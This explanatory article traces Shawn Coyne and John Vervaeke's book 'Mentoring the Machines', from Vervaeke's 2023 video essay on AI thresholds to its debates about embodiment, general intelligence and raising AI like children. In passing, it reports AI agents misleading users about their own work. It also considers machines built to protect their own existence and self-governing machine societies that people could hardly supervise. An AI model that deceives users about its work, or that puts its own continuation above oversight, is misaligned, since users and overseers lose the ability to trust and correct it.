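# Shawn Coyne and John Vervaeke's "Mentoring the Machines": from the 2023 video essay to the book

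## How the book came about

*Mentoring the Machines* is a book about artificial intelligence for general readers, by the editor and publisher Shawn Coyne and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. Coyne's company, Story Grid, began publishing it in the summer of 2023 as a series of four short parts, two of which have come out. The book grew out of a video essay that Vervaeke posted on YouTube in April 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict and produce language. Models of this kind run the chatbot ChatGPT. Vervaeke argued in the essay that people can still choose which further capacities to give machines, and Coyne built the book around the essay's comparison between making such machines and raising children.

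The book's practical concern is the alignment problem, which is how to get powerful AI systems to act in keeping with human values and flourishing. Neither author had specialized in that problem, and their backgrounds explain much about the book's form.

### The two authors

Vervaeke is an associate professor of psychology at the University of Toronto and directs its cognitive science program, according to his university profile. Cognitive science combines psychology, philosophy, linguistics, machine learning and other fields to study the mind. His teaching emphasizes models in which thinking depends on a living body and its surroundings as well as on a brain. He also taught a course on Buddhism and cognitive science for fifteen years.

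Outside the university, people know Vervaeke mainly for "Awakening from the Meaning Crisis", a series of lectures on YouTube. LessWrong's *John Vervaeke*, a wiki entry on a forum that often discusses reasoning and AI risk, describes the meaning crisis as a condition in which people, at least in Western societies, have very little trust in those around them, feel little control over their lives and lack good explanations for many of their experiences. The entry also notes that the forum had paid his work little attention, apart from a thread begun in 2021 in which one member summarised the lectures. So when he turned to AI, he had a following of his own, but not much of one among people who already debated alignment.

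Two theories from Vervaeke's academic work matter for the book. One is relevance realization, his name for the process by which a mind ignores most information and picks out what matters. He explained the problem it is meant to solve when the physicist Brian Keating interviewed him and Coyne for the podcast *Into the Impossible* (transcribed at Petersonsphere). There is more in a person's surroundings, more in memory and more that the person could do next than anyone could ever check. Searching through all of it and judging each item irrelevant would take forever, so the mind has to leave nearly everything out from the start, and a few things simply seem obvious. In his account, this creates a constant risk of self-deception, because the mind may leave out exactly what it needed.

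Predictive processing, which other researchers developed, is the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its input and correcting its errors. Vervaeke, Brett Andersen and Mark Miller brought the two theories together in a 2022 paper in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, and Coyne planned to use it in the third part of the book.

Coyne came to the project from commercial publishing. According to Story Grid, he started as an editorial assistant in 1991 and later worked at Dell, St. Martin's Press and Doubleday. He founded an independent publishing house, Rugged Land, and closed it in 2007. He then became a literary agent, and his clients included the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee and the novelist Steven Pressfield. In 2015 he published *The Story Grid*, a guide to how editors judge whether a story works, and a teaching business grew up around it.

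Coyne also has some training in science. His biography on the company's site lists a biology degree from Harvard in 1986 and thesis research in a toxicology laboratory. In the video that launched the book, transcribed at Petersonsphere, he said that he had once hoped to be a biochemist but disliked the laboratory and went back to stories, which he came to study as a way for people to solve problems. He calls the resulting theory Simulation Synthesis Theory. It combines Aristotle's *Poetics* and Joseph Campbell's work on myth with information theory, evolutionary theory and many other ideas. The biography mentions lectures and a teaching method based on the theory, but no academic publication. Vervaeke still rates it highly, and in the launch video he introduced Coyne as a philosopher of narrative.

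### From the essay to a first draft

Coyne and Vervaeke were already working together when GPT-4 came out. Vervaeke wanted to turn the "Awakening" lectures into a book and was talking to several publishers. Coyne told him he would not make the book a bestseller but wanted to make it a "permanent seller". Vervaeke recalled in the Keating interview that this settled the matter for him. The project moved slowly. Its 424-page first volume, Mastropietro and Vervaeke's *Awakening From the Meaning Crisis* (2024), came out in October 2024 with Coyne as editor. By then the AI book, which Coyne and Vervaeke had started later, had been on sale for more than a year.

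The video essay was online by 23 April 2023, when the blog New Savanna published a post about it, *An interesting video about the implications of current AI* (2023). Vervaeke appears in it with Ryan Barton and Eric Foster, the executive director and media director of the Vervaeke Foundation, which supports his work. The podcast version, Vervaeke's *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023), followed on 9 May and runs for an hour and 49 minutes.

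The blogger, who did not know Vervaeke, wrote half an hour into the essay that Vervaeke took the technology's power seriously and that his account of how it challenges people's sense of who they are was worth hearing. But the blogger disliked the title, which described Vervaeke as internationally acclaimed, and complained of too much talk about emergence and autopoiesis, the process by which a system such as a living cell keeps producing and maintaining itself. One early reaction is little evidence of what the wider audience thought, but it supports what Coyne had noticed about the essay's difficulties.

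Coyne got in touch almost at once. As Vervaeke tells it, Coyne said that the essay was important but pitched at an academic level, and offered to make it accessible by "stepping it down without dumbing it down". Vervaeke compared this to the transformers that reduce a power grid's voltage to what a house can use. He was doubtful because, he said in the launch video, other people had made him the same offer and he had not been happy with what they produced. But Coyne's work on the "Awakening" book had earned enough trust for Vervaeke to let him try. Coyne drafted the first part, and it convinced Vervaeke because the metaphors and analogies were new and the core of the argument was still there.

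That trial fixed the division of labour. Coyne supplies most of the narrative, metaphor and analogy, while Vervaeke oversees the argument's structure and scientific merit. Coyne seems to do most of the writing. He drafted the first part alone, and he described the third to Keating as something "I'm working on now", with ChatGPT to check some of his claims. So the book is better read as Coyne's rendering of Vervaeke's ideas, with Vervaeke's approval, than as a text they wrote together line by line.

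Coyne drew on more than the video essay. He credited five of Vervaeke's videos on AI and conversations about governance between Vervaeke and Jordan Hall. The conversations with Hall were his source for the book's emphasis on the commons, the life people share as neighbours and citizens, as distinct from the state and the market.

Both men presented the book as a public service. Coyne said that he and Vervaeke were "not emotionally or financially invested" in the future of AI, and he pledged 25 percent of all proceeds to the Vervaeke Foundation. His claim about their lack of investment is fair insofar as neither was selling AI. The pledge is less disinterested than it may sound, because the foundation supports Vervaeke's work and Coyne owns the company that published the book.

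### The plan for four parts

Early ideas for the title were along the lines of a "war of AI". Coyne dropped them for *Mentoring the Machines* after he decided to compare machines to children, and added the subtitle *Surviving the Deep Impact of the Artificially Intelligent Tomorrow*. The cover imitates a shot from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut enters the ship's computer to shut it down. The image is an odd choice for a book about raising machines, and the subtitle is somewhat alarming too.

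Coyne modelled the instalments on Charles Dickens and on Stephen King's *The Green Mile*, which appeared in six short volumes. He also chose this format because he thought the problem was urgent and wanted to reach people who could not understand it, when everyone explaining it to them, in his view, had an agenda. Finishing each part shortly before it came out would also let him keep up with events. The plan was to publish the whole series within five months. Anyone who ordered in advance would get all four parts in digital form and then a signed hardcover.

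| Part | Planned release | Publication record |
|---|---|---|
| One, *Orientation* | 1 August 2023 | Paperback dated 30 July 2023, Kindle edition 1 August |
| Two, *Origins* | 5 September 2023 | In podcast notes dated 4 October 2023; Keating had read it by the time of the interview |
| Three, *Thresholds* | October 2023 | Catalogue record created 18 July 2023; Coyne still writing at the time of the Keating interview |
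| Four, *Alignment* | November 2023 | No listing as of December 2026 |
| Complete paperback and signed hardcover | December 2023 | No listing as of December 2026 |

Coyne told Keating that the book's four parts copy the structure of Vervaeke's original talk, but the match is loose. The essay's description lists an overview, a scientific section and a philosophical one, and Vervaeke usually adds a spiritual side. *Orientation* corresponds to the overview and *Thresholds* to the central scientific argument. *Alignment*, which was meant to contain Coyne and Vervaeke's recommendations, corresponds to the essay's closing appeal. *Origins*, a history of the wish to build thinking machines, matches nothing in the description and looks more like Coyne's addition.

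### What Parts One and Two contain

*Orientation* (Coyne and Vervaeke's *Mentoring the Machines*, 2023) is a pocket-sized paperback of 114 pages, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The essay went up in April, and a little over three months later Coyne had written the book, Vervaeke had checked it and Story Grid had it on sale.

In a combative synopsis of the first part of Vervaeke and Coyne's "Mentoring the Machines", the publisher asks why Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and others are racing to build machines whose harms they cannot foresee, and accuses these "self-appointed masters" of gambling with everyone's future. The publisher also accuses governments and NGOs of "totalitarian strategies" and urges readers not to leave AI to either the market or the state.

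A long Goodreads review from December 2023 describes a calmer book. The reviewer found it short, clear and conversational, and took its main point to be that society has left the job of making sense of AI to market forces and the technocratic utopianism that goes with them. In her account, Coyne and Vervaeke treat AI as neither a cure for everything nor the end of the world, and return to basic questions about what intelligence is, what rationality adds to it and what wisdom adds to rationality. If intelligence is the general ability to solve problems, they also have to ask what counts as a problem. Many of the problems people care about most have no clear definition, so no fixed procedure will solve them and they require insight. They also ask whether a machine could come to care about its own existence, about others and about the truth, given that human care seems to depend on having a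 body and living somewhere in particular.

She thought these were the right questions but had doubts about comparing machines with children. Hers is the only detailed review of the four on the site, where the book has 19 ratings, most of them five stars. The ratings cannot show whether Coyne reached the general public he was writing for, because there are so few and many presumably came from people who already admired Vervaeke.

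*Origins* is 120 pages long. The publisher's description, on READO's *Mentoring the Machines* page, presents the history of AI as the latest episode in a human urge to crack codes. The atomic bomb showed in 1945 that people had cracked nature's code for energy, and in 1953 they cracked its code for information, the structure of DNA. The human mind was the last code left, and in mid-1956 a handful of ambitious researchers met to crack it. This must have been the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. According to the description, knowing what drove those people helps in judging what drives the people building AI today.

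The choice of 1945 came from Vervaeke, who had compared the arrival of AI to the atomic bomb in an earlier video that Coyne admired. In the launch video, the two went much further back, to the collapse of Bronze Age civilisation, and Coyne described the desire for machines wiser than ourselves as a desire to reach the heavens. The description of the finished part begins with the bomb, so it is hard to tell how much of that older history remained.

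### Parts Three and Four

*Thresholds*, Part Three, was bound to be the hardest part to write. It was to set out, step by step, how machines might reach consciousness, rationality and wisdom. Coyne planned to base it on three theories arranged in levels: relevance realization, predictive processing and, at the top, his own Simulation Synthesis Theory. The first two have a scholarly literature behind them, but he would have had to make the case for the third himself, in a book for beginners. By the time of the Keating interview he was calling the part a "very large project" that kept getting more complex, and he said it dealt with the nature of being, knowledge, reality and behaviour. The ambition of the part may explain why the timetable slipped, though Coyne did not say so.

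The online catalogue Open Library has a record of Part Three of *Mentoring the Machines* (Story Grid Publishing, 2023), listing two editions, each with an ISBN. An automatic import created the record on 18 July 2023, before Part One had come out. Publishers often register titles well in advance, so the record is evidence that Story Grid intended to publish Part Three in 2023. Coyne's remarks to Keating show that he had not finished it by then.

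When Vervaeke's podcast carried the Keating interview in April 2024, its show notes linked to Parts One and Two but to no other parts, according to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of shawn coyne*. In July 2024 the two men were still discussing the book as a joint project on a podcast hosted by Mark Miller, Vervaeke's co-author on the 2022 paper. They evidently kept working together, since Story Grid published the first "Awakening" volume that October. But no bookseller's or library listing shows *Thresholds* as published, and there is no trace of *Alignment* or the complete edition. Readers have only the introduction and the history, about 230 small pages, and still have to go back to Vervaeke's video for the argument about thresholds.

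## The video essay's argument about thresholds

Vervaeke summarized the essay's argument most concisely about ten months after posting it, on a panel that Ken Lowry hosted for his YouTube channel Climbing Mount Sophia. The other guests were the Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau. In *The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Pageau (2024) credited the essay with prompting the discussion. Vervaeke had previewed the argument for his supporters in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 04 16* (2023), the day before he planned to record the essay. The preview and the panel summary mostly agree, though the preview is more favorable to the machines.

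### Science, philosophy and spirit

Vervaeke divides the argument into a scientific, a philosophical and a spiritual strand. The scientific strand begins with the philosopher John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI does work that people used to do, such as a cash machine doing the work of a bank teller, but building it doesn't teach us what thinking is. Strong AI would be a machine that is really intelligent. Vervaeke traces that ambition to Thomas Hobbes, who proposed that thinking is computation. Descartes objected that matter, as the new science described it, has no purpose or meaning, while a reasoner seeks truth and needs meaning to do so. Vervaeke thinks proponents of strong AI have to answer this objection. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve many kinds of problems in many domains, falls somewhere between weak and strong AI.

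Vervaeke thinks that, by this standard, language models explain almost nothing about intelligence. People have already turned their judgments of relevance into statistical relations between words, arranged the internet around what catches their attention, and corrected the models' answers during training. The models depend on all of that, so how they work could not explain the intelligence of a chimpanzee, which has no language. Vervaeke said he had worried since about 2001 that people would "hack" their way to powerful AI before they understood intelligence. This is why he compared AI to the atomic bomb, whose early observers stood and watched explosions because they did not understand the radiation.

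In the preview he gave the models more credit. Deep learning already performs part of relevance realization, he said, because it compresses information and generates variations on it, much as evolution selects and varies. Predicting text is also a limited kind of predictive processing. He even took GPT-4's abilities as confirmation of some of his main claims about intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the view that we can learn nothing about it from these machines. It seems safer to claim only that engineers built them without needing a theory of intelligence, and so have trouble saying what they have built.

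The philosophical strand concerns rationality, which for Vervaeke means caring about truth enough to notice and correct one's own self-deception. He told the panel that intelligence accounts for maybe 30 percent of the variation in people's rationality, and for even less of the variation in wisdom. Engineers who only make machines more intelligent should therefore expect them to be clever but irrational. He thinks this has already happened, because language models make things up and do not care that they do.

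The spiritual strand is mostly about people. As machines take over more intellectual work, Vervaeke expects people to find their humanity in their bodies, which he connects with the soul, and in their ability to go beyond their present selves, which he calls spirit. Nobody can put either fully into words, or therefore into a training text. He expects some people to give in and become cyborgs, but others to hold on to their relationship with whatever they regard as ultimate. He therefore expects theology to become central again, a prediction he repeated in The Integral Stage's *SOUL OF A.I. #5*. This strand fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument, which goes on to consider giving machines bodies and the capacity for self-transcendence. If that worked, neither trait would still distinguish people from machines.

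### Why thresholds and not forecasts

After GPT-4 appeared, people circulated graphs of AI progress that curved steeply upward. Some predicted utopia from them and others predicted extinction within a year. Vervaeke called both predictions ridiculous, arguing that each graph followed only one of the many variables that shape what AI becomes and that people are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. He also argued that intelligence brings diminishing returns and that complex systems tend to collapse, so no machine could keep accelerating forever.

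Vervaeke proposed to talk about thresholds, points at which people must choose whether to give machines a further capacity. In the Keating interview he contrasted these choices with the earth's orbit, which continues whatever anyone decides. He ends the essay by warning that humanity faces a kairos, Greek for a decisive moment, which is described in his podcast notes as potentially the greatest the world has ever seen.

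Vervaeke told the panel that many of the predictions had proved premature in the ten months since the essay. That counts against the most extreme forecasts but is little evidence against more careful ones, and AI has kept improving quickly since then. A more serious problem is that machines may gain a capacity without anyone choosing to add it. Vervaeke himself stressed that engineers no longer program these systems in detail and that neural networks largely organize themselves. A robot body has to be built deliberately, but a model's ability to catch its own mistakes might improve just through training. It is also unclear who the "we" at the threshold is, since Pageau doubted that competing companies could hold back.

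### The choices in order

Vervaeke's first threshold is the decision whether to make machines genuinely self-correcting. Refusing has few drawbacks at first. But as the machines gain power, their errors do more damage, and a machine that is indifferent to people could kill them without intending to. Vervaeke expects companies to lose millions of dollars when their machines do things nobody predicted, and he thinks these losses will push the companies toward building self-correcting machines.

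Accepting this step means making machines that care. Vervaeke argues that information is relevant only to something with needs and concerns, and that a system to which nothing matters has no reason to prefer truth to error. The step also raises an ethical concern, because a being that cares can presumably fare well or badly. Bill Benzon, who wrote an early post about the essay on the blog New Savanna, recorded a question from the video: "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

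Caring, in turn, requires a particular kind of body, and a robot body alone would not be enough. Vervaeke explained this to Keating by comparing a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both organize themselves, but the paramecium also moves toward food and away from poison, seeking out the conditions it needs to exist. That makes it autopoietic, or self-making, and he thinks even the most elevated kinds of caring grew out of something this simple.

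Vervaeke told the panel that building such machines would be "wickedly expensive". He said, without giving a source, that training a language model already takes about as much energy as running Toronto for two weeks. Bodies would add the mining and transport of rare metals, he said, and make the alignment problem orders of magnitude worse. Benzon recorded another worry from the essay, that the pornography industry and the military would be the main drivers of embodied AI. But Vervaeke thinks that if people refuse this step, machines will never answer to norms of their own, and people will have to rely on programmed rules and hope that the machines do not organize themselves beyond those rules.

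Vervaeke's last step is to argue that there would need to be many machines and that they would need to be social. A learner that fits its past experience too closely mistakes accidents for patterns, while one that fits it too loosely misses real patterns. The right balance depends on the surroundings, so no single machine could be right for all of them. In *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 05 28* (2023), he gave the example of machines working at the cosmic and microscopic scales, which would have to fit the world differently. He also borrows an argument from Hegel that minds create standards of correction by recognizing one another, so the machines would need a culture.

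A viewer had asked whether autopoietic machines would have to evolve slowly, as species do. Vervaeke answered that they could develop within a lifetime and through culture, as humans did in the Upper Paleolithic, when thought and culture changed a great deal without much sign of biological change. He did not discuss the downside of this step separately, but it could be the most serious of all, because people would find it much harder to supervise a society of machines that sets its own norms than a single machine that only people correct.

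### "Align them to God"

If people take all of these steps, they will share the world with powerful beings that look after themselves. Vervaeke's proposal for living with them rests on roughly these premises:

1. Programmed rules will not hold a machine that can transform itself.
2. Giving it human values will not work either, because a rational being has to care about the truth for itself.
3. A machine that cares about the truth will find that reality exceeds its understanding, however intelligent it becomes, and this will make it humble.
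4. Care and humility can grow along with intelligence, and in history's sages they came with compassion for others.

Vervaeke concludes that people should orient machines toward the true, the good and the beautiful, and that if they do, they need not worry about how the machines will treat them. He summarizes this as "align them to God", using "God" in a non-theistic sense. In the April session he followed the theologian Paul Tillich in describing God as the ground of being, the source that makes it possible for anything to exist and be known, rather than as a person who acts in the world.

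Vervaeke foresees three outcomes. The machines may attain enlightenment and help people attain it too. They may fail, in which case people will learn what is special about themselves and get better at cultivating it. Or they may become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He considers this last outcome the least likely, because enlightened people in the past have stayed to help others.

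The joke shows a gap in the argument, because none of the three outcomes is bad for people. The first premise is reasonable, and the third has some appeal. But a machine could be humble about physics and still not particularly care about people. Many alignment researchers accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Vervaeke can reply that he means rationality, which includes caring. But caring about truth is different from caring about people, and the fourth premise has to connect the two.

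His evidence for that connection is Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. All three had human bodies and upbringings, and people remember them as sages partly because they were compassionate, so a brilliant truth-seeker who despised everyone would not have been included. These examples seem to us a weak basis for predicting how a new kind of being would behave, especially one whose makers designed it to protect its own existence.

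### Must a thinker be alive?

Vervaeke told the panel that there is no intelligence without life, because only a living thing processes information for its own sake. Schindler agreed, and added that people who discuss machine intelligence nearly always mean intelligent behavior, whereas intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. If something is defined by its function, he argued, anything else that performs that function can replace it. He also said that a living thing has a unity that comes before its parts, which it passes on when it reproduces, while a maker has to start from the parts. He doubted that anyone could put parts together and get the kind of unity that life and intelligence require.

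Vervaeke replied that airplanes really fly and do not just simulate flight. Engineers discovered that lift and propulsion, which come from the same mechanism in birds and insects, can come from separate ones. He also argued that a person is already a society of billions of living things, and that biologists are beginning to explain how a whole can constrain its parts without adding any special ingredient. He suspected Schindler of a hidden vitalism, the belief that life contains some extra stuff. Schindler denied this, saying he meant form in Aristotle's sense, which is not a kind of matter. By the end Schindler allowed that people might derive an artificial living thing from a natural one, by something like cloning, and said that the prospect was frightening.

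The two men were really arguing about whether people can make life. Both assumed that intelligence requires life, so neither had to defend that premise against someone who rejects it. Such a person could point to the airplane, which flies without eating, growing or maintaining itself. Perhaps problem-solving can be separated from self-maintenance, as lift was from propulsion. Vervaeke could answer that problem-solving without caring is not real intelligence, but then the premise is partly a decision about how to use the word. He does not use it consistently. In the April preview he called GPT-4 "highly intelligent" and also said that it does not really have intelligence yet.

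Benzon had a different complaint about autopoiesis and emergence, both of which he tends to regard as "stand-ins for things we don't understand". This is a little unfair to autopoiesis, since Vervaeke offers a test for it, which is whether the system seeks out the conditions that produce and protect it. But the complaint does apply to the next step, from autopoiesis to caring about truth, because a paramecium passes the test without caring about truth. Vervaeke says that evolution adapted simple caring to new uses, as it adapted the tongue for speech. That may be true, but it gives an engineer very little idea of how to get from a machine that seeks energy to one that loves the truth.

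The line between living things and machines is also less clear than Schindler's contrast between begetting and making suggests. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* argues that biological exceptionalism and outdated notions of "machines" are holding back several sciences. This supports Vervaeke against Schindler, but it doesn't show that a thinker must be alive.

### Do language models lack general intelligence?

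Vervaeke's other argument against the machines' intelligence can be tested with data. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever these scores have in common general intelligence. Vervaeke said that this pattern does not hold for language models. He said GPT-4 scored in the top ten percent on a Harvard law exam but could not write a good eleventh-grade philosophy essay. He and an academic friend also found its summary and evaluation of one of his talks generic and worth about a C in high school.

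Spearman's finding concerns whether members of a population who beat their peers at one task also beat them at others, so an uneven record of this kind does not settle the matter. To test Vervaeke's claim, researchers have to compare many models with one another, and those who did found the opposite.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Across the eight benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 percent in humans. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found that one factor accounted for 65.6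 percent of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, with some extra links between benchmarks of similar content.

Some of this correlation is unsurprising because, as Krakauer points out, newer models tend to be better at everything, they learn from overlapping data, and companies tune them to known benchmarks. The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models from late 2024 onward, when companies began to specialize in reasoning. The later group had only four models, so the decline is only suggestive. Still, the timing is unlucky for Vervaeke, because he made his claim in the period when the models' scores predicted one another best.

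He would do better to argue that finding a common factor does not show what produces it. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "general achievement" because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed the general factor in 156 models and then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people. The best models matched or exceeded the human range when the tests were in text, but did much worse with images. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen a box without reason. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with images alone and 0.989 when the same information was also given as text. People who had a record of their earlier moves scored about 0.98 in either format. So the models do have a general ability,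 but with weaknesses that would be unusual in people.

Vervaeke seems to have moved in this direction. The description of his May 2025 lecture, *What AI Can Never Be*, grants that language models "demonstrate forms of generalized intelligence" and bases its case against them on their lack of embodiment, caring and participatory knowing, the kind of knowledge that comes from being a certain sort of creature in a certain world. The concession may be grudging, since a chapter of the lecture is titled "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization". The lecture's title also claims more than he usually does, as he told both Keating and the panel that machines could in principle acquire the missing capacities.

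### Does self-correction need a body?

Apart from general intelligence, the chain of thresholds depends on the claim that real self-correction requires caring and that caring requires a self-making body. The mathematics AI systems have produced since the essay is a problem for this claim. They have proved hard theorems in formal languages, which let a computer check every step, and when the checker rejects a step, the system tries another. These systems correct their errors persistently and very successfully, although they have no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, don't care about anything.

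Vervaeke could reply that the machine is not correcting itself, because people chose the goal and wrote the checker. That is a fair reply, and the behavior of AI agents partly supports it. Developers have reported cases in which their agents misled users about what the agents had done. Most everyday work has no equivalent of a proof checker, and in that work a capable system can give a false account of itself. Vervaeke predicted something close to this when he said that people were building machines that were both highly intelligent and highly irrational.

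But these cases do not show that a body would help. Humans have bodies and needs, and they constantly deceive themselves and one another. Vervaeke himself holds that the processes that make living things intelligent also make them prone to self-deception. *Glamour muscles* (2023) raises a related doubt about robots, arguing that many of the supposed benefits of embodiment amount to different actions having different effects, which is true of technology in general.

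Evidence also suggests that self-correction comes in degrees. Haznitrama and colleagues used a card-sorting test in which the player must work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Weaker models often found the right rule and then drifted away from it, or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out. Stronger models did this less, and more of them reached the human range on this test than on the other two. None of the models had a body, so having one can't explain the difference between them.

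Schindler suggested a way to defend part of the claim when he told the panel that seeing the truth is profoundly different from being self-corrective. Vervaeke agreed at least that insight involves more than fixing an error, since a person who has an insight is drawn to the reality it reveals. On this view, a machine could become very good at correcting its mistakes and still never care about the truth. But that would weaken the economic pressure Vervaeke was counting on, because a company losing money to its machines' errors has little reason to pay for artificial life if it can reduce those errors with checkers and better training.

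## Coyne's idea of mentoring, and the role of the commons

If people ever build machines that care about their own existence, they will have to decide how to treat those machines. Coyne proposes mentoring, which means raising and guiding AI systems as possible persons rather than treating them as servants or enemies. He took the comparison to children from Vervaeke. In the launch video, he recalled Vervaeke describing the machines as our creations and saying that we already have a good model for handling our creations in how we raise our children. This comparison turned him away from his early titles about a war.

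Vervaeke used the comparison before he recorded the essay. Two days after GPT-4 came out, he had his third conversation about governance with Jordan Hall, who has a background in business. Hall asked how people could bring up "our problem child AI" out of love instead of fear. Vervaeke answered that the machines might be better than people at manipulating propositions and still be children in rationality and wisdom. In human children these abilities develop more or less together, so nobody has experience raising a being that is mature in the first and infantile in the other two.

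The general idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it instead of trying to build an adult mind straight away. Turing saw this as a way to produce intelligence, while Coyne is more interested in what people owe the machine and what they can hope for from it. In the Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a columnist recalled Turing's proposal and complained that today's companies release "adult" AIs, trained on huge amounts of text, and then act surprised when they give confident but unfounded answers. This complaint is awkward for Coyne because it suggests that most of a model's upbringing is over before the public can use it.

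### The argument from upbringing

Coyne never set out his argument formally, but it seems to go as follows. AI systems may become persons. Persons come to share norms because other people raise and care for them. So we should care for the machines if we want them to care for us.

To show how ordinary mentoring could be, Coyne described a new person moving into the neighbourhood. The neighbours say hello, explain how they do things and ask what the newcomer thinks, and somebody mentions which day the garbage goes out. His point was that everyone knows how to do this without technical training. A merit of the example is that the neighbours also listen, so the norms could change in both directions. But a new neighbour grew up somewhere, has roughly the same needs as everyone else on the street and probably wants to get along with them. Those are the things an alignment researcher would most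 like to know about a machine. Explaining norms to a finished language model also does not change its training, unless the company that owns it trains on the conversation.

It is doubtful whether there is anyone to mentor yet. Coyne spoke in the launch video of a "new form of life", but he also called the machines "potential persons" and later told Keating that machines with rationality and intentions of their own were still quite a long way off. Vervaeke told Ken Lowry's panel that no existing language model is anywhere near being autopoietic, as living things are. He says researchers must find out what kind of thing a machine is and how it could develop before they can know how to mentor it. He expects that mentoring to be something between teaching and therapy. Because the book is called *Mentoring the Machines*, readers could easily miss that condition and start treating a commercial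 product as a member of the family.

There is still a case for starting early. Hall argued that people inevitably build the values that actually motivate them, as opposed to the ones they profess, into what they make. If so, developers who treat a machine only as a way to make money may not be able to add concern for others later. Vervaeke also worried for the machines themselves, and thought it would be immoral to create a highly intelligent being that suffers from its own foolishness.

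Much human experience supports the step from upbringing to shared norms, but Vervaeke admitted to Keating that there are "no guarantees" with children. In a conversation Belshaw excerpted in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described love and caring for children as important parts of human intelligence. That supports Coyne's feeling that parents know something engineers may overlook, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to respond to care as a child does. Children are born ready to attach to adults and copy them, and they stay weaker than their parents for years, so their parents have time to correct mistakes. A machine might have neither the attachment nor the long period of weakness.

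Coyne also hopes that the machines will care for us in return, and gives our own safety as a reason to care for them. This conflicts less than it seems to with Vervaeke's advice not to align them to us at all, because good parents raise children to be good people rather than to be useful to their parents, and are usually glad of some affection later. Vervaeke said something similar on the panel about his students, some of whom now surpass him and come back wanting to reciprocate. But students come back partly because they are human beings who remember what a teacher did for them. Coyne's hope depends on machines having something like gratitude, and neither he nor Vervaeke explained where it would come from.

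### Pageau's objection and Vervaeke's reply

Pageau told the panel that the comparison with children was wrong, because a child comes out of our nature and we do not make it the way we make a tool. He believes in a real hierarchy of agency in which humans have a fixed place, and he could not see how anything they make could be more than a derivative of their own consciousness. He therefore thought an AI would be either a way for some people to increase their power or a parasite on human minds. He later added that a maker never creates the unity of a thing. Someone who builds a car, for example, gathers parts for a purpose that already existed.

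Vervaeke replied that people do make their children, "biologically" and "culturally", and that Pageau might be using the word "make" in two senses. He then argued that people can either program rules into a machine or mentor it. Since rules will fail once a machine can transform itself, he said, mentoring is "the only game in town".

The reply works well against the claim that nothing we make can be like a child. Much of what a grown person is does come from language, schooling and example, which people supply deliberately. The reply is weaker on biology, because parents don't design the body that makes a baby want comfort and company. A machine's designers would have to create those wants too, and the rest of an upbringing depends on them. The elimination argument also leaves out the option of not building self-transforming machines, which Vervaeke keeps open by calling that step a threshold.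 Even if programming fails, mentoring could fail as well.

Pageau also worried that people would worship the machines and so hand power to whoever controls them. His daughter's school had sent her a survey from the Quebec government asking whether students would tell their problems to an AI counsellor, supposedly free of human prejudice. He thought this already placed a machine above people. Vervaeke took the point seriously and said that this was why he called his ideal machines "silicon sages" and not gods. They would stand with people before the true, the good and the beautiful. Pageau doubted that too, because the wise in most traditions are nearly invisible and often hated by people who do notice them, which makes a hugely expensive system built to reach everyone unlikely to be a sage.

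Schindler was more concerned about what happens to the parents. He expected people to adapt their homes, music, cities and habits of mind to machines that do not care, and to become a little heartless themselves. Debates about alignment usually assume that people will stay as they are while the machines change. Real parents change as they raise children, often for the better. He argued that mentors could also learn the wrong things from their pupils, and Coyne's comparison offers no protection against that.

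### Simulation Synthesis Theory

Coyne's contribution to the theory behind the book concerns stories, one of the main ways people pass on norms. He places Simulation Synthesis Theory above relevance realization and predictive processing. In the launch video he connected it with wisdom and said the three theories together would help explain the stages by which a new kind of being could form in a machine.

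Coyne has published no full statement of the theory in connection with AI, so its content has to be drawn from his work on writing. There he uses the name for an inquiry into the structure, function and organization of narrative that he began in 1991. Its sources include the pragmatism of Charles Peirce and William James, Jung's psychology and the theologian Paul Tillich's idea of "ultimate concern". Vervaeke's use of the word "God" also draws on Tillich, which may partly explain why the two men found each other's work so congenial. Coyne applies the theory in lectures on *The Hobbit* and *The Matrix*.

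In *Coyne's Story Grid and Boyd's OODA*, Karaoguz explains Coyne's thinking about stories more fully, though without using the theory's name. Coyne regards a story as a tool for the mind that helps people survive, thrive and find meaning. Karaoguz gives the example of a friend's story about a wolf in the valley by the red tree, which makes someone who has heard it walk more carefully there and react faster. "Simulation" presumably refers to this, since the listener gets some of the benefit of an experience without the danger.

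In Coyne's scheme, each unit of a story, from a brief exchange to the whole plot, contains the same five elements:

1. An inciting incident upsets the existing situation.
2. A complication shows the main character that the present approach is not working.
3. A crisis forces a choice.
4. The character acts on the choice in the climax.
5. The resolution shows what came of it.

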